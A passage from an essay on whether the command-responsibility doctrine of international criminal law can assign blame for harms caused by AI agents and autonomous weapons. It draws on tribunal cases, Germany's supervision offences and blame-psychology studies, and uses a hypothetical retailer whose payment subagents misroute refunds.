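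Suppose a commander has trained and supervised the troops properly, but a soldier murders a prisoner. The commander does nothing about it, and no further crimes follow. Robinson thinks this commander has failed in a serious duty but cannot be a party to a murder that was already over.

The problem is even clearer when the crimes happened before the commander took charge. Prosecutors charged Amir Kubura, Hadžihasanović's co-defendant, with failing to punish crimes that soldiers had committed before he took up his post. In 2003 the tribunal's appeal judges ruled three to two that he could not be liable for those crimes. Robinson observes that if the law required no contribution, a commander could be guilty of crimes committed before the commander was born. Many critics still say the ruling leaves a gap in the law, and one panel of trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone declined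 to follow it in 2009.

Robinson would require that the superior's failure to do their duty at least raised the risk of the crime. By analogy, an operations manager who starts work in June and ignores the refunds that went astray in May could be responsible for similar errors in July, but not for those in May. Customers who lost money in May could still claim against the retailer, which was already operating then.

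### Blaming the nearest human

Part of Spadaro's case against treating machines as subordinates comes from the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who points out that a commander can neither count on an autonomous weapon to use common sense nor threaten it with punishment.

This is a serious objection to convicting a commander for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. It has less force if the commander could have limited the damage beforehand. A retailer that can't predict a payment subagent's exact errors can still limit the subagent's payments.

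If nobody can predict what a machine will do, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

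There is some reason to worry about this in the armed forces. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that commanders must already exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI they did not build. In Gaza, according to reports cited by Scharf and Bazzy, commanders demanded faster identification of targets, and one intelligence officer described pressure to "bring us more targets". The Israeli military began to use Lavender widely once its accuracy reached 90%. An analyst with twenty seconds for each name could hardly have corrected the remaining errors, but the people who decided to use the system presumably knew its error rate. Scharf and Bazzy add that people tend to trust automated systems too readily, and that designers often build this tendency into how a system presents its results.

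The doctrine, if applied properly, offers some protection against scapegoating because it requires effective control. A clerk who has 36 seconds to approve each refund can reject a single payment, but can't slow the pipeline, change its rules or shut it off. A court that examined the clerk's real powers would look instead at the managers who set the pace.

A court, or more likely an employer's own investigation, may wrongly treat the clerk's click as proof of control. The risk is greater if the log records every approval by the clerk but not the managers' decision to allow 36 seconds.

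### Psychological evidence about commanders and machines

Oimann and Salatino's *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) reviews psychological research relevant to blaming commanders for autonomous weapons. In one study, Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States how responsible a commander was for a war crime. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he or she had sent a human pilot or an autonomous system. German and American participants blamed the commander more for sending the autonomous system.

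But participants blamed that commander less than they blamed a human pilot who committed the crime, and they were also quite willing to blame the weapon itself. Part of the blame that would have fallen on a pilot therefore seems to go to a machine, which can't be held accountable.

Caspar and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when they give orders. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who delivered painful shocks on the commander's orders, and a victim. The researchers measured the volunteers' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. The interval seems shorter to people who feel they caused the result. Commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered a shock than when they gave one themselves, and agents had a weaker one when they obeyed than when they chose freely.

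In a later brain-scan study by Caspar and colleagues, areas linked to empathy were less active in people who decided which orders to give than in people who freely decided to act themselves. But commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human.

Oimann and Salatino do not conclude that commanders are blameless. People can be responsible without feeling responsible, and the law already holds commanders responsible for human troops even if they don't feel it. Oimann and Salatino's main practical worry, the reverse of Elish's, is that superiors may scapegoat machines, and may delegate too much to them because this helps superiors avoid blame.

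These studies measured feelings and judgments of blame, so they leave open the main question for a court applying command responsibility, which is whether the supervisor could have noticed the fault and stopped it. The experiments also did not involve anything like a chain of commercial AI agents. Still, they give companies a reason to name the person who must supervise each pipeline, since people who act through others may feel less responsible for the result.

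### How superiors escape

Critics who find the doctrine too lax can point to how much prosecutors must prove. The Yugoslav tribunal acquitted Halilović because he lacked control over the killers, and overturned Orić's convictions because nobody had established a subordinate's guilt. Both requirements would be harder to meet for AI agents, which are not legal subordinates and can't commit crimes. Developers who don't direct the agents' work would usually escape liability.

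There appears to be no reliable count of convictions that rest on command responsibility alone, so it is hard to say whether they are rare. Any count would depend on whether it included defendants such as Musema, who was also guilty of taking part in the crimes, and convictions that appeal judges later overturned, including the International Criminal Court's first under the doctrine. Even a low count would not prove that the doctrine is too lax, because some of the people acquitted may have been unable to prevent the crimes.

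Amann (2019), in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, argues that Bemba's acquittal went far towards excusing commanders who stay away from the field. The International Criminal Court has the resources to try only a few people, usually leaders rather than the soldiers who committed the crimes. If the leaders have an easy excuse, perhaps nobody will be held to account. Miles Jackson, another law professor in the same online debate, thinks the judgment introduced no new legal rule about distance. If so, the leniency came from how the judges assessed the evidence, and a legislature could not easily fix it by rewriting the rule.

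The Rome Statute also sets a more lenient knowledge test for civilian superiors, a group that would include almost every manager of a commercial AI pipeline. Robinson's reasoning partly justifies this leniency, since most civilian managers do not supervise armed people. It makes less sense for a manager whose AI agents could do as much harm as soldiers.

Victims may get nothing even if a court convicts. The Yugoslav tribunal could order the return of stolen property but could not award compensation. Article 75 of the Rome Statute allows the International Criminal Court to order a convicted person to pay reparations. That power depends on a conviction, so Bemba's acquittal ruled out an order against him.

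### When ignorance pays

Robinson argues that the Yugoslav tribunal's "had reason to know" test encourages superiors to avoid receiving reports. In his example, a commander tells the staff at the outset not to report any crimes by the troops. The staff obey, so no alarming information about the crimes that follow reaches the commander, and the test taken at face value leads to an acquittal. Robinson compares this to a rule that punishes a pilot who ignores a warning light but not one who never switches the warning system on.

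The tribunal's rule against deliberately avoiding information might apply to a commander who forbids reports, but Robinson thinks that rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the test.

The same test can be too harsh on a superior who does receive reports. If a report reaches a commander's desk during a crisis, the information counts as available even if the commander had no reasonable chance to read it.

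Both problems could easily occur in the same company. Suppose the retailer's monitoring software sends a duty manager 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. The 390th reports payments to the wrong cards, but the shift ends before the duty manager reads it. On a literal reading of the tribunal's test, the duty manager had reason to know. The head of operations, who decided that one person should read all the alerts and told staff not to pass any on, received no information and may escape liability.

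The doctrine can be both too strict with a person who receives warnings and too lax with a person who arranged not to receive them.

The "should have known" test would be better in both respects. A court would ask whether the duty manager was seriously careless in not reaching the 390th alert, and whether the head of operations should have set up a better system. But changing the knowledge test would not affect a developer who has no control over the payments, however much the developer knew.

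Scharf and Bazzy think accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant and also apply to developers. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted him as an accessory for contributing weapons and other support to an attack on the village of Bogoro.

However, Katanga's conviction depended on his awareness of the group's criminal plans. A developer who never tests a model for dangerous errors will know less than one who does, so a rule that covers only knowing contributions would also reward ignorance. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which would remove the reward for ignorance but bring back Damaška's objection to convicting negligent people of intentional crimes.

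### A lesser offence of failing to supervise

Courts could meet Damaška's objection by convicting the superior of poor supervision instead of the subordinate's crime. Judge Shahabuddeen suggested this in his dissent in Kubura's case, writing that he preferred to read the tribunal's Statute as punishing the commander's own failure to act. Robinson agrees that this would resolve the contradiction, but he thinks the international courts can't adopt it because their statutes make the superior a party to the subordinate's crime. The question remains unsettled, and *New court, same division* (2022) presents the Bemba case as an example of the continued confusion.

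A national legislature is free to choose. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, which dates from 2002, has separate provisions for different degrees of fault:

- Under section 4, a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same punishment as the perpetrator.
- Section 14 covers a superior who fails to supervise a subordinate properly, if the subordinate then commits a crime that the superior could have foreseen and prevented. The maximum is five years in prison if the failure was intentional and three if it was negligent.
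- Section 15 punishes a superior who fails to report a subordinate's crime, also with up to five years.

This is probably the best answer to Damaška, because the conviction describes what the superior did. It works less well for a commander who forbids all reports. If that commander did not actually know of any crime, the German offence of poor supervision may be the only one available, although Robinson would consider the commander as blameworthy as many accomplices.

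The German provisions would not solve the problem of AI agents, since they still require a subordinate who commits a crime. A legislature could drop that requirement by modelling the offence on Park's case, without having to treat software as capable of committing a crime.

### Strict liability and war torts

Other scholars would remove the need to prove fault. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake under which taking part in an AI-assisted military system could be enough for criminal responsibility, whatever the person intended. It draws on the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that can make participants in a criminal plan guilty of further crimes they did not intend.

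Scharf and Bazzy reject this for several reasons. Even the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise requires that the further crimes were foreseeable, so it is not strict liability. It is also a weak precedent, because critics call it "guilt by association", the Rome Statute does not include it, and the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply it. International criminal law has also traditionally required a guilty mind for serious crimes.

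These are good reasons not to imprison people who were not at fault, but they have little bearing on compensation. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed that states should be answerable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law would still apply to people who were to blame.

Crootof's proposal has two clear advantages over stretching command responsibility. Victims would have a defendant who could afford to pay, and they would not need to find a guilty officer first. But the proposal would be hard to enforce, because victims often have no court where they can sue a foreign state. A customer usually has less trouble suing a retailer, so a similar rule might work better in commerce than in war.

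### Whether civil use removes the complaints

Using command responsibility in civil cases against companies would remove most of the objection about guilt, because compensation is not a punishment. Some of the objection would return if courts held managers personally liable, since a €600,000 bill could ruin an operations manager whose only fault was missing an alert. A legislature could reduce that risk by limiting personal liability to managers who ignored a clear warning.

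Applying the doctrine in civil cases would do less to answer the complaint that it is too lax. Customers could get their money back, and the lower standard of proof would make control and knowledge easier to prove. But developers without control, and companies that buy services they can't inspect or stop, would still escape liability under the doctrine. Courts would have to rely on negligence and product liability to hold those companies liable.

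Civil claims can also make a company the scapegoat. Customers know the shop where they bought the kettle, so they will usually sue the shop. A small shop whose contract requires it to cover its suppliers' losses may then have to pay for a fault that only the payments firm could see or correct. Legislatures could prevent this by making such clauses unenforceable when the shop had no practical way to discover or stop the fault.
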